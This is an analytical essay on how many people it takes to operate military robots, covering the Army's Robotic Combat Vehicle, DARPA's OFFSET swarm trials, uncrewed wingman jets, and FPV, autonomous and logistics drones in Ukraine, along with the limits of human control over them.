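Suppose a robot can search a field unattended for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. The operator spends minutes 0 to 2 on the first robot, minutes 2 to 4 on the second, and so on. The operator finishes with the fifth robot at minute 10, just as the first needs attention again. The fan-out is 8/2 + 1 = 5, and a sixth robot would have to wait.

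The same answer follows from the share of the operator's attention that each robot needs, which Olsen and Goodrich call robot attention demand. Here each robot needs two minutes in every ten, or a fifth of the operator's attention, so five robots take up all of it.

Under the formula, better software and better controls are equally valuable. Doubling the neglect time to 16 minutes raises the fan-out from five to nine, and so does halving the interaction time to one minute. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) therefore judged a robot's autonomy and its interface together in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. A teleoperated robot has a neglect time of about zero, so its fan-out is one however good the controls are.

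Robots also lose time while they wait for a person to notice them, decide what to do or finish with another machine. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, took up the formula for drones, and later versions add a waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example also waits two minutes for attention, the fan-out drops to 8/(2 + 2) + 1 = 3.

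This correction is easiest to justify when the operator spends the waiting time working out what the robot has been doing. If the robot waits only because the operator is busy elsewhere, the operator could attend to six robots in a 12-minute cycle, but each would stand idle for two minutes. The lower figure then reflects how much idleness a commander will accept, since an idle robot may be tolerable in a search but could be fatal under fire.

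### What it leaves out

The basic formula assumes identical machines doing separate jobs. Crandall and Cummings (2007) say that their robots perform independent tasks, and they expect mixed teams to raise additional issues. But military robots often depend on each other. Two may block the same street, or one may have to scout before another can move.

The formula also uses averages, so a fan-out of five that is correct in quiet conditions does not hold when an enemy makes every robot need help at once. If five robots come under fire together and each needs two minutes of the operator's time, the operator reaches the last one after eight minutes.

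Neglect time depends on the person as well as the machine. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, based their version on activity time, the time a robot keeps working effectively before it needs a new command. But an operator may not want to leave a robot alone for that long, especially if it is armed. In the example, an operator who checks each robot after three minutes instead of eight has a fan-out of 3/2 + 1 = 2.5, even though the robots are just as capable. This is probably part of the reason earlier formulas have tended to predict more robots than people manage in practice.

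The formula leaves out two things that matter particularly in war. It doesn't account for time when the control link is down and the operator can't give the robot any attention. It also counts only the operator, so it would exclude the Predator's mechanics and video analysts.

Finally, the formula can never give an answer below one, because it assumes that one person can give a machine all the attention it needs. The Army's next armed ground robot needed more attention than one person could give.

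### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Army began work on the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) in 2019, eight years after it ended work on the last armed robot from Future Combat Systems. According to AFCEA, a military electronics association, the robots would scout ahead to give commanders more time and distance, or replace soldiers in especially dangerous work, such as breaching obstacles or checking for chemical weapons.

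The U.S. Army planned light, medium and heavy versions of its Robotic Combat Vehicle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*, the heavy version was to be as survivable as a crewed vehicle because the Army didn't consider it expendable. In January 2020 the Army announced prototype contracts with QinetiQ North America and Textron.

In July and August 2020, before the prototypes were ready, soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado used two control vehicles based on the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, to direct four substitute robots. Roque's *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment* reports that the substitutes were converted M113s, an older carrier. Developers already wanted a longer radio range and software to recognise targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features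 in live-fire exercises*. General Ross Coffman, who led the effort, said of sending robots into the worst places, "We're not there 100% yet." A second trial followed at Fort Hood in Texas in 2022. *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022) describes it as a source of soldiers' feedback for later buying decisions.

Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024) reports that, after tests at Fort Irwin in California, Army leaders expected to need one control vehicle with five soldiers for every two robots. One soldier would drive the control vehicle, and the other four would work in pairs, with each pair operating one robot. The fan-out would therefore be 0.5 robots per operator.

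Even this proved too optimistic. In late July a cavalry unit set out to run four robots from two control vehicles on scouting and security missions. The commandant of the Armor School said the platoon needed a third vehicle to operate the robots effectively. The Army didn't say how many people each vehicle carried. If each carried five, the four robots needed 15 people, or nearly four per robot, about the crew of an Abrams tank. An RCV would still have put fewer people at the very front, but it would hardly have reduced the total number needed.

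Breaking Defense gives no speeds, distances or counts of stoppages, so it is hard to judge how well the robots drove. The Army did not expect early versions to have much autonomy, and soldiers would have to stay close by and teleoperate them for the foreseeable future. This means a neglect time near zero. That limit doesn't fully explain the third control vehicle, because each robot already had two people. Perhaps the crews couldn't drive, scout and track the rest of the platoon at once, or perhaps the control vehicles needed protection.

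Better driving software could have freed one person from each pair, but the Army was paying for two separate efforts to develop it. Its own vehicle laboratory ran one, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, ran the other. Companies were unsure how the two would fit together, so the Army called a meeting in November 2024 to explain.

In March 2025, *Army taps Textron’s Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say* (Breaking Defense, 2025) named the winner of the competition to build the robot. The Army cancelled the programme about two months later. *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* (Breaking Defense) reported the decision, citing a general's email, a day after the Pentagon announced a large reorganisation of the Army. Two senior defence officials then confirmed the cancellation to Defense Daily,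 in *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*.

IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* gives complexity and rising costs as the reasons for the reset. By August 2025 the Army had in mind a successor based on commercial vehicles, with a price limit of $650,000 each. The limit addresses the complaint about cost, but even a cheap robot is expensive to run if it needs two operators and a share of an armoured control vehicle.

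### A hundred machines at Fort Campbell

DARPA took nearly the opposite approach in its OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which used small, cheap robots that drove and flew themselves. The programme's manager, Timothy Chung, told The Defense Post that he didn't want 100 to 250 soldiers or marines "running around with joysticks in their hands, heads down". He wanted a single operator, working alongside a swarm commander, to direct the robots.

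The last trial took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the work of one of the two teams, led by the contractor Raytheon BBN. The team's drones cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, and its wheeled ground robots about $3,600. The robots looked for printed markers that stood for civilians, enemies, bombs and clues. Some markers could "neutralize" a robot by short-range radio. The robot then had to stop its task and either seek a simulated medic or go back.

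One person, called the swarm commander, normally directed this team's robots. The commander worked in a room with no view of the swarm and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. Before each session the team prepared a mission plan in phases. The commander decided when to start each phase and gave extra orders as information came in, such as to survey a certain building. The software normally chose robots that were suitable and near enough. Each robot planned its own route, and a drone with a low battery could hand its task to another. Adams, quoted by her employer, Oregon State University, compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

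If a drone flies for 15 minutes between orders, an operator with a fan-out of 100 has about nine seconds of attention for each machine. Nobody could examine and redirect 100 drones individually at that speed. The commander instead gave one order to many robots at once, in one case to nearly sixty. With ten groups of ten, the operator would have about 100 seconds for each group. Fan-out for swarms therefore has to be measured in groups instead of machines, which assumes that the robots in a group can handle the details themselves.

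A mass launch left many robots blocking each other's paths. They tried to clear these blockages themselves, but if one lasted, the commander could order a robot to move a set distance and plan again. The formula assumes that robots can act independently, but these robots failed to do so before the swarm had left the launch area.

### How many were real

Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* reported that one person directed 130 robots at Fort Campbell. According to the detailed records, however, many sessions mixed real robots with simulated ones, which looked much the same to the commander, and many of the robots the team laid out did not take part. The table shows three of the larger sessions.

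| Session | Commanders | Robots available | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | One | 91 real; 30 simulated added later | 74 real robots deployed in the first 35 minutes; 103 robots deployed after the simulated ones joined |
| 17 November, from noon | One | 118 real planned, 81 after a restart; up to 125 simulated | Network failures kept almost all the real robots on the ground for 90 minutes; some older drones then fell in high wind |
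| 18 November, afternoon | Two | 140 real; 50 simulated | 110 robots deployed, despite repeated network failures |

The team had only 91 real robots ready on 16 November, so at least 12 of the 103 were simulated. Simulated drones are a fair test of the interface because the commander still has to attend to them, but they need less attention than real ones because they never crash or block each other. The best evidence for one person directing real machines is the figure of 74, which is still far more than the RCV's one robot for every two operators.

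Adams and colleagues also estimated how hard the commanders were working. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software produced an estimate every five seconds. About 3 percent of the 12,181 estimates showed overload, but on 16 November, when important visitors were watching, the share was 16 percent for the first 35 minutes. The longest overload of the trial lasted just over four minutes and came the next day, as the commander struggled with the failing network.

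These estimates probably understate the strain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's visual load from an older computer model of a person supervising a single aircraft, even though they expected vision to be one of the job's heaviest demands. The noise meter also failed much of the time. Heart and breathing rates, however, could make the estimates too high, because nerves can raise them without any extra work.

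Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours every week. They knew why the software behaved as it did and could fix some faults during a session. An ordinary soldier might do as well after enough training, but this trial didn't test that.

The commanders disliked having to choose individual robots. In some sessions a commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, because the software would have given tasks to real drones too and a mistake could have injured staff in the launch area. One commander said that without automatic selection they were "stuck in the mud" and couldn't think about anything larger. One of the two also recalled "flying blind" when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

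The swarm also needed people besides its one commander. Staff watched for accidents, changed drone batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and ran the computer that passed on orders. One person walked through the launch area with a radio device to revive neutralised drones. Many of these jobs were specific to the trial and might disappear in a finished system, but an army would still have to charge and repair the robots.

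The mobile-phone network that carried the orders in OFFSET often failed, even though no one jammed it. Robots out of the base station's sight lost contact but could keep working, which is an advantage over an RCV. OFFSET shows that one trained person can send a large swarm to search a town. Because the robots carried no real weapons, OFFSET gives little reason to think that the same person could make a hundred careful decisions about whom to kill. If a person had to approve every shot and each of 100 robots sent one request every 15 minutes, a request would arrive every nine seconds on average.

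### Uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is applying the idea to larger and far more expensive machines. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. The fighter pilot already has an aircraft to fly and cannot also steer a second one by video.

JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), from a military research centre in Germany that advises NATO, describes how such aircraft are generally meant to work. A human operator gives the aircraft a task, which can be changed during the flight, and the software carries it out without continuous control. For example, a pilot might order one aircraft to search ahead with its sensors and another to jam an enemy radar. The software would fly each aircraft, keep it clear of the others and operate its equipment. Because the pilot would also be flying their own aircraft, they would have much less attention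 to spare than someone whose only job was to supervise.

A hypothetical example shows how flying reduces a person's fan-out. If each uncrewed jet takes a fifth of a person's attention, someone on the ground could direct five, while a pilot who spends half of their attention on flying and fighting could direct only two. The pilot's limit will be lowest in a fight, when both the pilot's own aircraft and the wingmen need attention.

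JAPCC also allows for an operator other than the pilot, either in a command aircraft or on the ground. This would relieve the pilot of this work but add another person and a longer link, which would bring back some of the Predator's problems. JAPCC leaves detailed tactics to later documents, so it doesn't specify how a pilot in a fast-moving fight would approve a missile shot.

In June 2026 the Air Force cleared its first CCA for production and gave contracts to General Atomics and Anduril (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It bought the mission software under separate contracts (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). Accounts differ on how many software companies are involved. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, gives six, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production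 Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* describes a continuing competition with three firms besides the two aircraft makers. They may be counting different stages of the competition.

In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink named the General Atomics aircraft the FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's the FQ-44A Fury, according to *Vengeance and Fury* (Stassis, 2026). The Air Force now wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032, which *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) describes as an increase over its recent plans.

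Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reported on 2 December that in the latest test a prototype of the General Atomics jet had launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay. A combat aircraft has to be able to do this safely, but a successful launch is little evidence of how many such aircraft one pilot can direct. The Air Force has set a target for the number of jets, but no one has yet shown in combat how many people it will take to use them.

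### When soldiers take the controls

The Army meanwhile went back to smaller ground robots. From 3 to 13 March 2026, its 2nd Cavalry Regiment tried out several companies' machines at the Grafenwöhr training area in Germany. *2CR Tests Cutting Edge Robotic Tech During xTech|Edge* (Saldivar, 2026) describes the event, xTech Edge Strike, as a way to involve soldiers directly in judging robots for infantry work.

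Each maker's robot came with its own controller, a problem the JAUS message standard had been meant to solve more than twenty years earlier. Separate controllers limit fan-out because an operator with two robots from different companies has to put down one controller, pick up the other and remember how it works. This switch counts as interaction time, and it takes longer when the operator is tired or under fire. The Army had already learned from soldiers in earlier trials to keep controls simple, as the title of DefenseScoop's *‘The simpler, the better’* suggests.

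Some systems did worse once soldiers ran them without the vendor's help. The OFFSET result has the same weakness, because expert operators need less time for each robot and know when they can safely ignore it. A company's demonstration can therefore overstate fan-out even if it is honest. A fairer test would have soldiers run the robots on their own after the company has trained them.

The limited autonomy of the robots at Grafenwöhr still reduced their operators' workload. If a robot can follow a track for one minute and then needs one minute of steering, its fan-out is two, but few soldiers would want to run a second robot on such a tight schedule. They would gain more by using the free minute to watch for drones or talk to the rest of the squad. An army that judges autonomy only by the number of robots per person would miss this benefit, which infantry will probably notice first.

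The trial made it possible for Army units to order a robot called UNEX, though they don't have to buy any. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army awards XTech win to ABRIS DG unmanned support vehicle* reports that the robot's maker, ABRIS DG, was one of five winners and gained access, through an American partner, to the ten-year contract that allows these orders.

In May, soldiers from the squadron that had tested the robots practised evacuating casualties with ground robots in Lithuania, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army tests robotic casualty evacuation in Lithuania exercise*. An operator can leave a supply robot behind a wall while dealing with another machine, but few would leave a robot carrying a wounded soldier alone for long, however well it drove.

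## Small attack drones in Ukraine and the loss of the radio link

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small drone that its pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. It normally needs the pilot's attention for the whole flight. It often carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it hits.

Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, out of about two million drones of all kinds, according to CSIS's 2025 study of Ukrainian autonomy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026) says that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95 percent (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). He had built his policy around drones, so he had a reason to prefer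 the higher figure. Both figures count attacks, and most attacks by unguided FPV drones miss.

### One mission and its crew

Suppose a reconnaissance drone spots a truck several kilometres behind the Russian front line, and the truck's position appears in Delta, Ukraine's battle-management software. A commander decides the truck is worth attacking, and an engineer prepares the explosive charge. The pilot flies an attack drone towards the truck by video while another crew member watches the sensor feeds and looks for signs of electronic warfare. The truck may have moved, so the pilot has to find it again with the attack drone's camera and steer the drone into it.

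According to CSIS, it takes three to six people to hit one target with one FPV drone, and an attack with several drones needs a pilot for each. The US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle needed two operators per robot, not counting any other personnel.

Armies accept this because the drones are cheap and the crews can stay out of sight. A 2025 report by Jack Watling of RUSI, a British defence institute, found that armed drones had made about 15 kilometres of ground between the two armies almost impassable, according to Defense One's *Ukraine isn’t just hurling attack drones; they’re waging real robot warfare*. Ukrainian units use bomber drones to lay mines behind a Russian position, then send FPV drones against anyone who tries to bring equipment forward on foot or in a light buggy. By July 2026, The New York Times's *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*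 described a "kill zone" wider than the 18-mile range of standard artillery shells.

All this takes a lot of people. One national programme, the Drone Line, pays for over 1,000 specialised crews, according to DroneXL (2026). If each crew is the size CSIS describes, they need 3,000 to 6,000 people, not counting anyone to cover time off.

### Where the link fails

The control link is most likely to fail close to the target. CSIS's 2025 study describes large Russian jammers with powerful generators that disrupt radio over a wide area, and small portable ones that protect a single valuable vehicle or position out to about 200 or 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses that distance in 7 to 11 seconds, which is when the pilot has to aim.

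Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, said Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfered with its drones. Even with no jammer nearby, the pilot can lose the video feed when the drone descends towards its target and a hill or row of houses blocks the signal.

Even an unbroken link can be too slow. CSIS mentions signal delays of two to three seconds. A truck moving at 36 km/h travels 20 to 30 metres in that time, so the pilot has to aim at where it will be. Chasing the truck from behind is easiest, because a drone flying at 100 km/h then closes on it at 64 km/h. A head-on approach closes at 136 km/h and leaves the pilot less than half as long to correct a mistake.

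### Better radios and cables

One answer is to make the radio link harder to break. The American company Skydio designed its older drones for US requirements of the early 2010s, when jamming was hardly a concern, and gave them fixed frequencies. Russian jammers cut the drones' links, and the company developed a successor that resists jamming. The German-designed Vector reconnaissance drone scans for a free frequency and switches to it. Crews can also use a second drone as a relay.

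With better radios or relay drones, the pilot can still choose another target or break off the attack until the last moment, as long as the link holds. But the opponent can learn to jam the new frequencies, and a relay requires flying another drone, which may also be lost.

The owner of a network can also cut users off. In a message on leaving office, Fedorov listed the shutdown of Starlink for Russian forces first among his achievements and said it had weakened their drone operations, according to DroneXL. This risk also matters to Ukraine, because Fedorov wanted operators to be able to control a battlefield drone from any city in the country, as he told RBC-Ukraine. That would move pilots out of danger but make them depend on a much longer link.

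A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone avoids jamming altogether. The picture stays clear when the drone drops behind a hill, and the pilot keeps full control until impact. Russia was quicker to use such drones in large numbers, according to Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*. Fedorov said there that fibre-optic drones were Ukraine's second priority, after defence against Russian glide bombs, but would not discuss progress.

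A long cable is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and can't fly for as long, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. As with ground robots, the cable limits range and can break, but a break is worse for a drone, which can't stop and wait. A cable also doesn't make aiming easier or reduce the number of people a mission needs.

### Terminal guidance and its hit rates

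Terminal guidance flies the drone for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot still finds the target by video, then marks it on the screen and hands over control. One program follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it, so the attack continues even if a jammer then cuts the link.

A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100 and fits on ordinary FPV drones. A soldier can learn to use such modules in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice.

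Software can follow a target without identifying it. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, homes in on a moving object that stands out from its background. It can't tell an armoured vehicle from a car, so the pilot must do so. Some Ukrainian systems can also recognise types of target and point them out to the pilot.

The best-known hit rates come from CSIS's interviews, published in March 2025.

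| Type of mission | Success rate | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most small, cheap FPV drones, without guidance | 10–15% | Front-line operators |
| Highly skilled pilots, without guidance | 30–50% | Front-line operators |
| Drones with guidance | 70–80% | Several Ukrainian military organisations and companies |

These are estimates by people involved in the war, not the results of a controlled test. The companies sell guidance systems, and the military wants money and equipment for its drone units. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, used to work in Ukraine's defence ministry, but she probably wasn't trying to exaggerate its progress. In Nover's interview, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, she recalls Ukrainian contacts telling her they were still far from real killer robots.

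CSIS concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which is lower than most of its own figures imply. For that comparison, it puts the success rate at 10 to 20 percent without guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it, an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. For highly skilled pilots, the improvement is only 1.4 to 2.7 times. Guidance therefore helps inexperienced pilots most, and an army that is expanding its drone units quickly will have many of them.

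The average number of drones needed for one hit is one divided by the hit rate, or about 6.7 drones at 15 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent. If an unguided drone costs $500 (a made-up price) and guidance adds $100, a hit costs about $3,300 without guidance and $800 with it.

A commander may want more certainty than an average gives. If each drone has a hit rate of *p*, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* drones hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 90 percent sure of a hit, a crew needs 15 drones at a hit rate of 15 percent but only two at 75 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, because a single jammer protecting the truck may stop all the unguided drones.

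These numbers fit well with CSIS's own comparison of one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. However, some hits would only damage a tank, because the guidance of early 2025 could reliably hit the tank but might miss its weak points.

Terminal guidance also saves crew time on each target hit. In this example, the same crew hits five times as many targets in the same number of flights, a benefit that fan-out doesn't measure.

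Despite these advantages, Ukraine started slowly. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a percent of the number it built that year. Russia went further with the Molniya. According to CSIS's study of Russian drones, every mass-produced version of the Molniya has basic homing software, and Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025.

### What the pilot can no longer correct

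With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the target, but does so earlier. CSIS reports that target-recognition software once worked from about 300 metres away, but by 2025 it worked from an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 11 seconds to cover 300 metres, 36 seconds to cover one kilometre and 72 seconds to cover two. A longer lock-on range gives better protection from jamming, but more time passes between the pilot's decision and the drone's arrival.

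If the radio still works, the pilot can watch the approach and make small corrections, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thin. Once the radio fails, the pilot can't stop the drone from hitting its target, even if a civilian walks up to it or the soldiers beside it raise their hands. The software may also switch to another moving object by mistake, and the pilot may not find out.

The pilot is therefore in the loop when choosing the target. During the approach, the pilot is on the loop, but only while the link works. A designer could make the drone abandon its attack when it loses contact, but then a jammer would again be enough to protect the target.

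| | Better radio or relay | Fibre-optic cable | Terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| Who flies the final approach | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Effect of jamming near the target | May end the attack | None on the control link | Little, once the software has locked on |
| Can the pilot still intervene? | Yes, while the radio works | Yes, unless the cable breaks | Only while the radio works |
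| Main drawback | Opponent can adapt the jamming | Weight and limited range | Nobody may be able to stop a mistaken attack |

A cable is the best of the three for human control, and its limits are mostly practical. Terminal guidance suits an army that needs longer range or has too few skilled pilots. Losing the last half-minute of control hardly matters when the target is fixed, such as an empty bunker, but it matters much more on a road that civilians also use.

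### How autonomous is the V2U?

Russia's V2U, an attack drone with a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres, may not need a pilot to choose its target. CSIS's July 2026 paper seems to contradict itself about such machines. It says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on board the machine itself, but later says that "Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

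By June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence had said that the V2U drone could use AI to search for and select targets, according to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). The drones it had examined were weak evidence for this. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that they carried a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network, so a Russian operator could have been in contact with them.

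Later wrecks provide stronger evidence. CSIS's study of Russian drones reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, but those intercepted in October and November had no means of outside communication. Nobody could have steered the later drones or approved their targets after launch.

A drone that navigates without an operator or satellite signals does not necessarily choose its own targets. It can find its way by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already doing this in the 1980s. The V2U reportedly also has software trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and people, which makes it capable of choosing targets, but how often it does so is harder to establish.

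According to a report from May 2025, seven V2U drones left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. But the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so a person may have redirected these seven.

A drone's autonomy is also difficult to judge from its flight. The maker of the Lancet, another Russian attack drone, said that its automatic guidance had improved and that Lancets had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought that a person had probably steered the final approach. CSIS suggests that V2U drones fly in formation by recognising marks painted on each other's wings, but calls this an inference.

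CSIS's first statement holds up because it sets a high standard. An end-to-end autonomous drone would receive only a goal, then plan its route, find a target and decide how to strike it, whereas people still plan the V2U's mission. The second statement is reasonable for the V2Us of late 2025 if "fully autonomous" means only that the drone selects and attacks a target without an operator. There is strong evidence that these drones had no operator, and good but less direct evidence that they selected targets. In its longer study, CSIS says more cautiously that Russia has "likely" fielded such a system.

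### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

Stronger evidence of target selection came from another drone, used in a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The attack killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian officials and experts who had examined the wreckage.

The drone was a Molniya flying in a group of about six. None was transmitting radio signals, and the Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The onboard computer was not encrypted, so experts could examine its contents. They found pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that, they said, showed which kinds of target the drone would recognise and attack. They believe an operator set the petrol station as the destination and the software picked the exact point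 to hit, such as a propane tank.

A person therefore chose the place before launch and made no later decision, so nobody could check whether customers were at the pumps. With terminal guidance, by contrast, a pilot looks at the target perhaps half a minute before impact. The software still doesn't remove all human responsibility, because somebody sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city.

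All the technical findings come from the Ukrainian side. The reporters saw the computers in two similar drones, but the newspaper did not show wreckage from the one that killed the three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) repeats the newspaper's account, so it adds no independent support. Still, missing antennas and readable code are much better evidence than a drone's behaviour in the air. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

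### Ukraine's rule on human decisions

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. The article also says Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons as a class.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) instead describes the rule as a ban on using AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, that would forbid terminal guidance, which Ukraine buys and uses openly. UNITED24 Media's version fits practice better, because a pilot can verify a target before handing control to the software.

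Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is an illusion, because operators feel pressure to defer to a faster machine. This pressure is a serious problem when software proposes targets and a tired soldier approves them, but less so with basic terminal guidance, where the pilot finds the target and the software only follows it.

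Ukraine may already have gone beyond its rule. In June 2026 New Scientist published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, in which the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten drones flew into an area with no connection to an operator and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target. The crew had to send other drones to check the results, and found that the ten had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovskyy is the only source, he works in the industry that would sell such weapons, and the government has not confirmed the test.

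Fedorov's account is harder to dismiss because he had just run the ministry. He told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had carried out test strikes in occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. It was not yet in mass production. A month earlier, while still minister, he had called cheap drones that search for and destroy targets the next step in the war, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. Without a radio link, no one can verify the target a drone chooses. To use such drones widely, Ukraine would have to change its rule or decide that choosing the area beforehand counts as verification.

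## Ground robots on Ukraine's front line

Small attack drones have made it dangerous for either army in Ukraine to move anything near the front, including food and ammunition. Ukrainian units now send much of their supplies forward on ground robots, which also bring back the wounded. The defence ministry counted 31,398 such missions in October 2026. American ground robots took several years in Iraq and Afghanistan to complete a similar number.

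### The last kilometres

An army normally supplies its front line in stages. Large trucks drive to distribution points in the rear, pickups and then all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles take the loads further, and soldiers carry them the rest of the way. Bidochko (2026) points out in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that every transfer makes the load smaller and creates a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can spot.

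Because of drones, soldiers must walk more of the way to and from the front line. According to RAND, Russian forces can spot and strike nearly everything that moves up to 20 kilometres from the front line. Soldiers told Kyiv Post that the three-axle trucks NATO armies rely on can't survive there. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Soldiers also need more supplies than before, because scattered, dug-in units use more batteries, jamming equipment and building materials.

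A person carries about 20 kilograms on average, according to Media Center Ukraine's *3rd Assault Brigade revolutionizes logistics* (2025). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) gives a robot's usual load as 200 to 300 kilograms, so one robot trip replaces 10 to 15 trips on foot. Heavy aerial drones also replace soldiers on foot, and Bidochko reports that they deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions.

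### What the official totals count

The ministry takes its mission counts from Delta, the battle-management software that Ukrainian units also use to find targets. A unit plans a supply or evacuation trip in Delta. Specialists from Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, later verify the result, and the unit earns "ePoints" to spend on equipment. The monthly figures below come from Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), and the last column adds them up.

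| Month in 2026 | Missions | Total since 1 January |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 | 15,471 |
| March | 9,072 | 24,543 |
| April | 11,028 | 35,571 |
| May | 14,059 | 49,630 |
| June | 16,663 | 66,293 |
| July | 19,935 | 86,228 |
| August | 25,136 | 111,364 |
| September | 28,491 | 139,855 |
| October | 31,398 | 171,253 |

Most other official totals fit this table. The ministry's "over 66,300" missions is the total to the end of June. Bidochko's figure of more than 100,000 by 20 August also matches the count for 2026, so it doesn't cover the whole war. Small differences remain because the ministry has revised some months. For August, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gave 25,143, seven more than the later figure, possibly because checkers rejected a few reports.

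The count leaves out assaults, mine-laying and unreported trips. It probably also leaves out most trips on which the robot never arrived, because units earn points for verified results. So we can't use the count to work out how often robots fail.

Some of the growth may come from better reporting. According to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*, the number of units reporting missions rose from 117 to 230 in five months. If those figures apply to January and May, the average unit reported 64 missions in January and 61 in May. All the growth would then come from additional reporting units, some of which may have used robots before they began reporting. Bidochko treats the same figures as the number of units using robots, which is a stronger claim.

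The increase since May is harder to explain by reporting alone, but it has begun to slow. Missions rose by about 5,200 from July to August, but by only 2,900 from September to October.

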